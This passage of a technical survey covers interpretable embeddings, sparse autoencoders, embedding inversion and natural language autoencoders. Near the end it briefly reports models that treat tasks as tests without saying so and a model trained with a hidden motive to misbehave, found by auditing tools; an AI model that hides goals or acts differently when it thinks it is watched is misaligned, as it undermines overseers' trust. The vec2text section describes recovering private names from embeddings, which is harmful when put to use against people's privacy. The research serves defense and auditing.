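| CQG-MBQA, retrained | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Best opaque embedding for each task | none | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

Accuracy and cognitive load both rise with the number of questions. Oda and colleagues recommend the third level, because moving to the fourth adds a lot of load for little accuracy. The table supports this for similarity and clustering, but in search the fourth level scores 4.3 points higher than the third.

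Raising the threshold reduces the load because fewer answers are yes, but accuracy is highest at a threshold of about 0.3. With a high threshold and the same number of questions, general questions tended to work better than a random selection of specific ones. The answer to a specific question is no for nearly every text, so the answers provide little information about any of them.

A person can also read the parent questions instead of the detailed ones. Oda and colleagues report that this lowers cognitive load without reducing accuracy. This is true by construction, because the embedding still contains the detailed answers and only the list people read gets shorter. But the shorter list can be wrong. The model that checks implications accepted more than 67% of links for many pairs of levels, so many of the accepted links could be bad. In the paper's example, a question about whether information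 appears in a clinical or educational context has a parent about physical or anatomical concepts, which doesn't follow.

Cognitive load counts the questions answered yes for both texts, but doesn't test whether people understand them. It also leaves out questions answered yes for only one text, though these affect the similarity score too. Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of the questions and say a fuller human evaluation is needed.

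### Whether a coordinate answers its question

In QA-Emb's original form, a language model reads both the text and the question, so it is answering that question even though its answer may be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested such answers on 54 datasets and found that they were fairly accurate on average but close to chance on some questions. When asked whether a text was about mathematics research, the models answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry.

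In CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical method, the small network receives only the opaque embedding, so changing the question's wording after training would not change the coordinate. The network has learned some pattern in the embedding that went with yes answers in its training examples, and that pattern may not be what the question is about.

The training set-up makes such mismatches likely. Each network in the hierarchical method has about 8,200 parameters and learns from only 100 texts. Half of these texts come from the cluster that produced the question, so the network can do well by recognising the cluster's general topic rather than the answer to the question. The opaque embedding may also lack the necessary information. Text embeddings often reflect negation too weakly, yet one of the questions is about the absence of alarming conditions.

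One of the paper's examples seems to show the problem. When asked whether the article was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, the model answered yes for both the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" and an informal reply to it. Most people would probably say no to both.

The explanation of a similarity score is still partly faithful, because the score does depend on the ones and zeros, and a shared 1 does raise it. But the description of that 1 may be false. To check a coordinate, a tester can collect texts on the same topic that have different correct answers to its question, have people answer the question, and compare their answers with the coordinate. A stricter test is to edit a text so that only one answer should change, and check that the other coordinates stay the same.

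### Reserving a direction for one concept

Someone who cares about only a few concepts can leave most of the embedding unreadable and fix where those concepts go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this with "red" in small autoencoders that compress and rebuild colours. They scaled every vector $z$ to length 1, chose the first axis as the direction $v$, and added this loss for examples labelled red:

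$$1 - z \cdot v$$

This falls as the vector turns towards the axis. Another term raises the cosine between each pair of vectors to the power of 100 and penalises the average. A cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 becomes only 0.00003, so the term separates colours whose vectors nearly coincide and hardly affects the rest.

About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to put red on its axis. Removing each vector's component along that axis raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network produced mid-grey instead. The removal did not affect lime, cyan, purple or the greys.

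Permanently deleting the weights for that coordinate damaged cyan as much as red. The labels had pulled red towards the axis, but nothing had kept other colours off it. A second design pushed all examples away from the axis while the labels pulled red towards it. Deleting the coordinate then raised the error on red by 0.34 and left cyan intact. A coordinate's label can therefore be correct but incomplete, and deleting the coordinate is one way to check whether it is.

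These results come from the most selective of 60 training runs for each design. Across all runs, deleting the coordinate had a less consistent effect than temporarily removing red's component. Colours also have clear boundaries and only three underlying dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested the method on language, where people would disagree about the labels and a network might also represent the concept elsewhere.

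### Explanation scores as training goals

In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) rewarded an encoder for properties of its explanations, which are maps of how strongly each part of an image influences the embedding. A noise score is high if the map for a real image differs from the map for random noise. A variance score is high if different coordinates depend on different parts of the image.

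Bertolini and colleagues used these scores in training an autoencoder and a classifier together on handwritten digits. With three coordinates, accuracy rose from 93.7% to as much as 95.1%, and with ten, from 97.7% to as much as 98.0%. Most settings helped, but with two coordinates one setting reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 87.8%. Because the classifier was trained alongside the encoder, these results don't show that the representation was better for a new task. They also didn't test whether people found the coordinates easier to read. *Bort* (2022) similarly reports that constraints meant to make networks explainable improved classification, including on ImageNet.

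### When readability costs accuracy

Readable coordinates lose little accuracy when they cover the distinctions a task needs. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, converted BERT's 768 coordinates into 65 named ones, such as "Taste" and "Happy", and used them to estimate how much words had changed in meaning. The best linear conversion had a rank correlation of 0.667 with human judgments, compared with 0.645 for the original embedding. With only 37 test words, this gain could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. Changes in meaning often involve broad properties that the named coordinates include. "Terrific", for example, became more pleasant and less fearful.

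SPINE's results were more mixed. Its version of GloVe beat the original on six of seven tasks, but its version of word2vec beat the original on only three. Some of the gains may come from having 1,000 coordinates instead of 300, which gives a simple classifier more features to use. Both versions were worse than the originals at measuring how similar two words are. With 2,000 or more coordinates, SPINE became more readable but much less accurate. In the extreme case, every word would have its own coordinate, so anyone could read the coordinates, but they wouldn't show how words are related.

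With the coherence penalty, the small language model's accuracy at filling in missing words fell only from 52.9% to 52.4%, but training took roughly twice as long.

In these studies, making embeddings readable lowers performance most on search, where the fourth level of questions scored 31.6 and the best opaque embedding scored 58.0. A relevant document may differ from thousands of others only in a name or a number, which a general question doesn't capture. BM25, whose coordinates are words, scored 43.2 on the same task, so readability alone doesn't explain the questions' lower score. In Benara and colleagues' smaller search test, BM25 put a correct document first for 69% of queries, QA-Emb for 34%, and the two combined for 71%.

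A designer could also rank documents with an opaque embedding and display the answers to a few questions beside each result. That would keep the embedding's accuracy, but the answers would describe the documents without explaining their ranking.

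## Splitting a dense embedding into sparse features

Another option is to make an opaque embedding readable with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. SPINE did something similar for word vectors, using 1,000 coordinates. Recent dictionaries for text embeddings have more than 10,000 features, and a language model usually names them.

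### More directions than coordinates

A plane can fit only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart. Suppose "animal" points to (1, 0), "vehicle" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "food" to (−0.5, −0.87). A text about animals, with strength 2, has the embedding (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths.

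A text about both animals and vehicles, with strength 1 each, is at (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three feature directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are detectable but at half their true strength. If all three features have strength 1, they cancel out and the text is at (0, 0), the same point as a text with none of the features.

Superposition means storing more features than there are coordinates, and it works only if few features are active at once. Large spaces have much more room for it. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 away from zero, so thousands of features can share the space with little interference.

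### Training the dictionary

The autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $z$ has one entry per feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. In the basic version, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and training minimises

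$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

so $\lambda$ is the price of using features.

In a small example, the three directions above are the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and both $b$ terms are zero. An embedding at (1.8, 0.3) has dot products of 1.8, −0.64 and −1.16 with these directions. Only the "animal" feature is active, so the reconstruction is (1.8, 0) and the squared error is 0.09.

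The penalty also makes activations too small. In this example the loss is $(1.8-z)^2 + 0.09 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1.8 - \lambda/2$, or 1.7 if $\lambda$ is 0.2. The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated text can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

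### Naming the features

Researchers then go from a collection of texts to a tested explanation in five steps:

1. Embed the texts and train the autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. For each feature, collect the texts that activate it most.
3. Ask a language model what these texts have in common, and use the answer as the feature's name.
4. Give another model the name and some new texts, half of which activate the feature, and ask it to predict which ones do. Guessing scores 50%.
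5. Change the feature in a query or document and check whether the search results change as the name predicts.

### How much search quality survives

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on embeddings from SimLM, a search model. The embeddings represented 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a search dataset. The dictionary had 32 times as many features as each embedding had coordinates.

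They then searched with the reconstructed embeddings. MRR@10 is the average, across queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. The intruder test works like word intrusion, but a language model tries to pick the intruder from ten passages, the other nine of which strongly activate the feature. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Active features per text | MRR@10 | Recall in top 1,000 | Intruder found |
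|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.411 | 98.6% | not applicable |
| 128 | 0.371 | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 97.3% | 80.8% |
| 32 | 0.328 | 96.4% | 85.9% |

An embedding reconstructed from its sparse features keeps enough information to find roughly the right passages but loses some of the detail needed to rank the best one first. Using fewer features makes each feature more coherent but the search less accurate.

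Given a list of named features, people picked the matching passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. They also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. The most informative version of this test paired an irrelevant passage in the top 1,000 with a relevant one that SimLM had ranked lower, so choosing the more relevant passage would give the wrong answer. People were right 92.1% of the time. But they might have only looked for names that appeared in both the query's list and the passage's, which would work even if the names were false.

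### A vocabulary for BM25

BM25 normally counts words, but it can count features instead. Park and colleagues tried a similar formula on their features and got an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25 on words. The features can connect a query about the "womb" with a passage about the "uterus". However, the researchers trained the autoencoder on the same passages they searched.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by training on general web text. They also applied the autoencoder to individual token vectors, with 32,768 features in the dictionary and 16 active per token. For each text, they summed each feature's activations, took the square root and used the result in place of a word count.

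BM25 weights a feature that is active in $n$ of $N$ documents by $\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$. With 1,000 documents, a feature active in ten of them gets a weight of 4.5, and one active in 400 gets 0.4. This weighting suits a vocabulary with a few very common terms and many rare ones. The features had roughly this distribution, although nobody had trained them for search.

In the table, BEIR is the average score on 15 search datasets, where 1 is a perfect ranking. LIMIT is recall in the top 20 on the test built from combinations of documents.

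| Model | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, BM25 on features | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, BM25 on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | not given | not given |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| BERT, without search training | not given | 0.245 | not given | not given |
| BM25 on words | 0.419 | not applicable | 94.9% | not applicable |

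BERT's low score suggests that the useful vocabulary comes from training for search. Contriever's score on LIMIT improves about 19-fold, although the paper's text gives the figure as over 25-fold. This improvement shows that Contriever computes more than its single vector conveys. It doesn't show that the stored embedding contains the missing information, because the features come from the token vectors before the model combines them into one.

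Gemini 3 Pro sorted the features by type. About a third responded to particular words, such as "bridge", and about a tenth responded to narrow ideas, such as buying. Most of the rest responded to broad topics, such as archaeology.

### Changing a feature and watching the results

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a top-k autoencoder on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences embedded with E5. It had 12,288 features, 32 of them active per sentence, and explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. GPT-4o-mini named each feature from the sentences that activated it most strongly, with the option of answering that they had nothing in common.

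For one query, about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, Shin and Kim set the feature named "Industrial Safety" to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes to rules and permits moved up. This change fits the feature's name, but Shin and Kim don't report what happens when another active feature is set to zero.

The edited query was also a reconstruction, so some of the change may come from information the autoencoder had already lost. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use an edit that avoids this problem when steering language models. They compute the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, change the feature and add the error back:

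$$x_{\text{edited}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{edited}}) + e$$

In the small example, the error is (0, 0.3). Setting "animal" to zero and adding the error back gives (0, 0.3), so only the animal part has changed.

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) address cases where a document's purpose, or the questions it answers, may affect its score without showing up as a readable feature. They had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents. They trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. An explanation lists the features that are active both in the query and in at least one of the document's four vectors, which are its own embedding and the three predicted ones.

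For a query about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary sparse autoencoder gave vague shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found a more specific one, "Surplus value and capitalist profit". But this feature was active only in a predicted embedding, and the search model had scored the original embedding.

Cai and colleagues therefore tested the features on the original document embeddings. Erasing the directions of the features shared with the query lowered the similarity score on all seven datasets, and keeping only those directions raised it. The drop was larger than with the ordinary autoencoder. Erasing the same number of features absent from the query raised the score, and keeping only those features lowered it.

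Features that are active in the query tend to pass this test even if their names are wrong. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and the document is (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71. Erasing the document's first coordinate lowers it to 0, and keeping only that coordinate raises it to 1, whatever the coordinate stands for. Xetrieval also had more shared features, and the comparison used those most active in both texts.

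Another of their experiments is more convincing. They used 30% of the queries to select features associated with relevant results, then changed those features for the remaining queries. Weakening them made search worse on most datasets, while strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening the same number of other features made search worse. So the selected features are useful for search, but this experiment doesn't test the names given to them either.

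### Absorption, splitting and misleading names

Sparsity can keep a general feature from activating on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose the "animal" feature points to (1, 0), the "mouse-like" feature points to (0, 1), and a text about mice has the embedding (1, 1). Using both features gives a sparsity penalty of 2. A single "mouse" feature pointing to (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the text equally well with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. With top-k, it also takes up one of the k active features instead of two. Once training reaches this solution, the "animal" feature is zero for texts about mice.

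This failure is called absorption. You can recognize it when a feature matches its name except on a few inputs where it is unexpectedly inactive. If someone removed the "animal" feature from a query that mentions mice, the mouse content would remain.

Features can also split. A larger dictionary might replace an "animal" feature with "small animal" and "large animal", and neither version is obviously right. A tester can detect splitting by training two dictionaries of different sizes and looking for several features in the larger one that point in nearly the same direction as one feature in the smaller one.

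A feature's name can be wrong because it is based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. One of Shin and Kim's features responded to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax. If the top ten sentences had all been about football, the name would probably have been wrong for the warship and the hero. Testing names on texts that activate the feature weakly helps catch these errors.

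The choice of texts that don't activate the feature also affects the test. If a feature responds only to dogs but is named "animals", the name will pass a test against random texts, because few of them mention any animal. Texts about cats would reveal the mistake, because they fit the name but don't activate the feature.

Shin and Kim also cite the low average cosine between their features, 0.04, as evidence that the features are distinct. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have an even lower average, so a low cosine is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

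### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

In the most thorough study of this problem, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs. A feature counted as reappearing in a run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The researchers repeated this with other types of autoencoder. The last two columns give the shares of features that reappeared in at least 95% and at most 5% of the other runs.

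| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Training for longer didn't eliminate the instability. With 64 active features, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. All runs also used the data in the same order, so these figures probably understate how much independently built dictionaries would differ.

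The 30% and 52% figures aren't directly comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's method, counts a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder weights match the same partner. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and allow several features to have the same partner.

Their main defence of sparse autoencoders is that the unstable features matter less. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

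They also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same subspace, so the runs may be describing it with different axes. In an artificial test, they spread 80 true features through 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The test shows that sharing a subspace can make features unstable, but not that this explains every unstable feature.

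A practical remedy is to train several dictionaries and build a new one from the features that recur. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed embeddings nearly as well as the originals. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method improves agreement between runs. It also disputes the gains claimed for archetypal autoencoders, another proposed remedy, and attributes them to shared starting weights.

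Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of instability in a single run. On a small language model, 64% of features reappeared in both of two other runs with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Six simple statistics distinguished stable features from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active.

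The best single predictor of a feature's stability was how close its direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Unexpectedly, crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Matching features also tended to respond to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. This supports the cosine threshold of 0.7, which may seem lenient because it allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart to match.

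These studies used activations inside language models, so the percentages may be different for text embeddings.

### Comparisons with simpler baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. In their strongest baseline, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic naming and 0.73 on editing facts in a language model, while fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72.

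However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room to learn. A direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance fell from 85% with full training to 58%. But predicting a property from one feature worked as well as with full training, scoring 0.70 in one comparison, so doing well on that test is poor evidence that a dictionary is meaningful.

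Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth type, top-k, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

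*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating sparse autoencoders. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The most reliable test trains small probes on 113 datasets, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar designs. A small lead on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a new type of autoencoder is better.

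Steering also has a simple competitor, which is prompting the model for what one wants. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting and other simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at making a language model write about a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the benchmark used poorly chosen and poorly named features. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the strength of each edit separately. Steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. This shows that some features work well for steering if people can find them, but not that the typical automatically named feature does.

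### Whether the model uses a feature

A name can predict a feature's activations even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically generated names for the features could still score highly. Repeating the training revealed a problem that these scores did not show, because few of the features were stable across runs.

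In embedding search, using a feature means that it affects the similarity score. Leaving out the constants and reconstruction errors, if the query has activations $a_i$, the document has activations $c_j$ and the directions are $w_i$, the dot product is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, c_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

A feature can therefore affect the score even if the query and document don't share it. In the three-direction example, a query with the animal feature at strength 2 and a document with the vehicle feature at strength 1 have a dot product of 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1. An explanation that lists only shared features leaves out these terms.

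To test whether the score depends on what the name describes, a tester can:

- use the name to predict which results will rise or fall, on queries that played no part in the naming;
- change the feature in the original embedding and add the reconstruction error back;
- make edits of the same size to other active features, and along unnamed directions that are equally similar to the query;
- repeat the test with a second dictionary and with a partly random one.

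Shin and Kim did the first of these for individual queries but had no comparison edits. Cai and colleagues had comparison edits but didn't use the names to make predictions.

To test an edit to an activation inside a language model, the tester has to run the rest of the network. Replacing the country features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" should change the country the model gives but not the language. If a partly random dictionary can produce the same change, the edit shows that the direction can be used to control the output, but not that the model computes with it as a separate unit.

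## Translating a representation into sentences

A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector into features, and somebody then has to name each one. A language model can skip that step by writing sentences directly from the vector. Researchers use this to recover the text that an embedding came from, which they call embedding inversion, or to describe what the vector encodes. They can easily check recovered text against the original, but they have no correct description to compare a generated one with.

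### Recovering a text from its embedding

Attacks published in 2020 recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), which extends inversion to stored images of pages. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a much stronger method called vec2text:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from the embedding.
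2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main tests.

Suppose the text is "The mouse ate the cheese" and the first guess is "A rat ate some cheese". The corrector has learned from many such pairs which changes of wording tend to remove the difference between the guess's embedding and the text's. If the cosine between the two embeddings reaches 1, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts hardly ever share an embedding.

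| Embedding model | Length of text | Method | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 32 tokens | First guess only | 0% |
| GTR | 32 tokens | 50 corrections | 40.6% |
| GTR | 32 tokens | 50 corrections, following several guesses at once | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 50 corrections, following several guesses at once | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50 corrections, following several guesses at once | 8.0% |

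A recovered text can reveal private information even when it doesn't match the original exactly. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token extracts from clinical notes that contained invented names. It recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and found that vec2text could also recover some passwords, though it did worse on longer texts.

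In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. Many health questions follow a set pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", so vec2text may be guessing part of the text from its knowledge of English. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well it would guess without the embedding.

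Vec2text needs many pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and access to the embedding model during the attack. Later attacks need less. With 1,000 leaked samples, *ALGEN* (2025) scored about 46 out of 100 on Rouge-L, which measures how much of the wording an attack recovers in the right order. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a corrector that works on embedding models it wasn't trained on. Zero2Text, a 2026 attack that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) summarises, needs no leaked pairs or training in advance, but it must query the embedding model.

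Adding random noise to stored embeddings helps against the original attack. Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of GTR's 768 coordinates. The noise vector then has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} = 0.28$, compared with 1 for the embedding. Search quality fell by only 2%, while the recovery score fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each coordinate to 8 bits also hindered recovery while preserving search quality. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a network to remove the noise. It is therefore safest to protect stored embeddings as carefully as the texts they came from.

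### Why recovered text is not an explanation

Stretching one coordinate of the toy vectors changed the mouse's nearest neighbour, but an inverter could recover the word "mouse" from the vector before or after stretching, so its output wouldn't show which property determines the distances. Like a powerful probe, an inverter can also recover information that a simple readout couldn't use.

The input text may also leave out what someone wants to know. A language model's activation can encode a word the model is going to write, or information it has inferred about the user, and recovering the prompt perfectly would not reveal either.

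### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe the contents of an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model is the one people want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer turns one of the target model's activations into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation.

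To read an activation $h$, the verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with $h$ in place of the embedding of one token. It writes an explanation of a few short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer $h$ came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its final activation into the reconstruction, $\hat h$. Training minimises the average squared error:

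$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

The average of the four toy objects is (0, 0), and each object is at a squared distance of 2 from it. If every explanation gives only the kind, "an animal" or "a vehicle", the best reconstructions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The squared error is 1 for each object, so the FVE is 0.5. If the explanations also give the size, the FVE can reach 1.

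The first of two training stages is a warm start, which is needed because an untrained verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

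The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning, because ordinary gradients can't pass through a choice of words. It writes several explanations of an activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. Suppose it describes the mouse's activation, (1, −1), as "a vehicle", "an animal" and "a small animal", and the reconstructor turns these into (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The squared errors are 5, 1 and 0, so "a small animal" gets the highest reward. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. Training both this way raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

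The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. Using the warm start and penalizing large departures from its writing style kept the explanations in ordinary English.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line.

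Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a direction, $\Delta$. They then added this direction to the real activation, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

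Using the difference between the reconstructions cancels any errors they share. The edit worked about half the time, and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

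The direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely, in which case the result wouldn't show that the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a direction that made odd answers more common, and a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't add the word "odd" or any particular number. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

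### Audits and false details

Anthropic has used these explanations to look for problems in models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

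Another use is to detect when a model treats a task as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate exercise, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. When the auditor couldn't search the model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% with other tools.

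The explanations also contain many false details. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

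### Asking an activation questions

Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models that receive an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" They learn from examples with known answers. An oracle is more convenient than a general explanation for someone who knows what to ask. But the question can suggest an answer, so the oracle may guess something plausible without reading it from the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because it explains an activation without being given a question, although its explanation may not mention what the user wants to know.

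AVPO, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), first tries to recover the original text from an activation. A different model then answers questions using only the recovered text, so a user can see whether a mistake was already in that text.

To train the part that recovers the text, they generate several versions and score each one:

$$0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

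$G$ is 1 if the question-answering model gets the main point right, and $D$ is 1 if it gets a chosen detail right. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers match the original. A version with the right main point, the wrong detail and $A = 0.5$ scores 0.35 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.50. Training then makes higher-scoring versions more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

The table gives results for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. LatentQA and UAV are other methods that answer questions directly from an activation. The first column of scores covers ordinary texts, the second covers identifying what a harmful request asked for, and the last two cover patients' names in clinical summaries.

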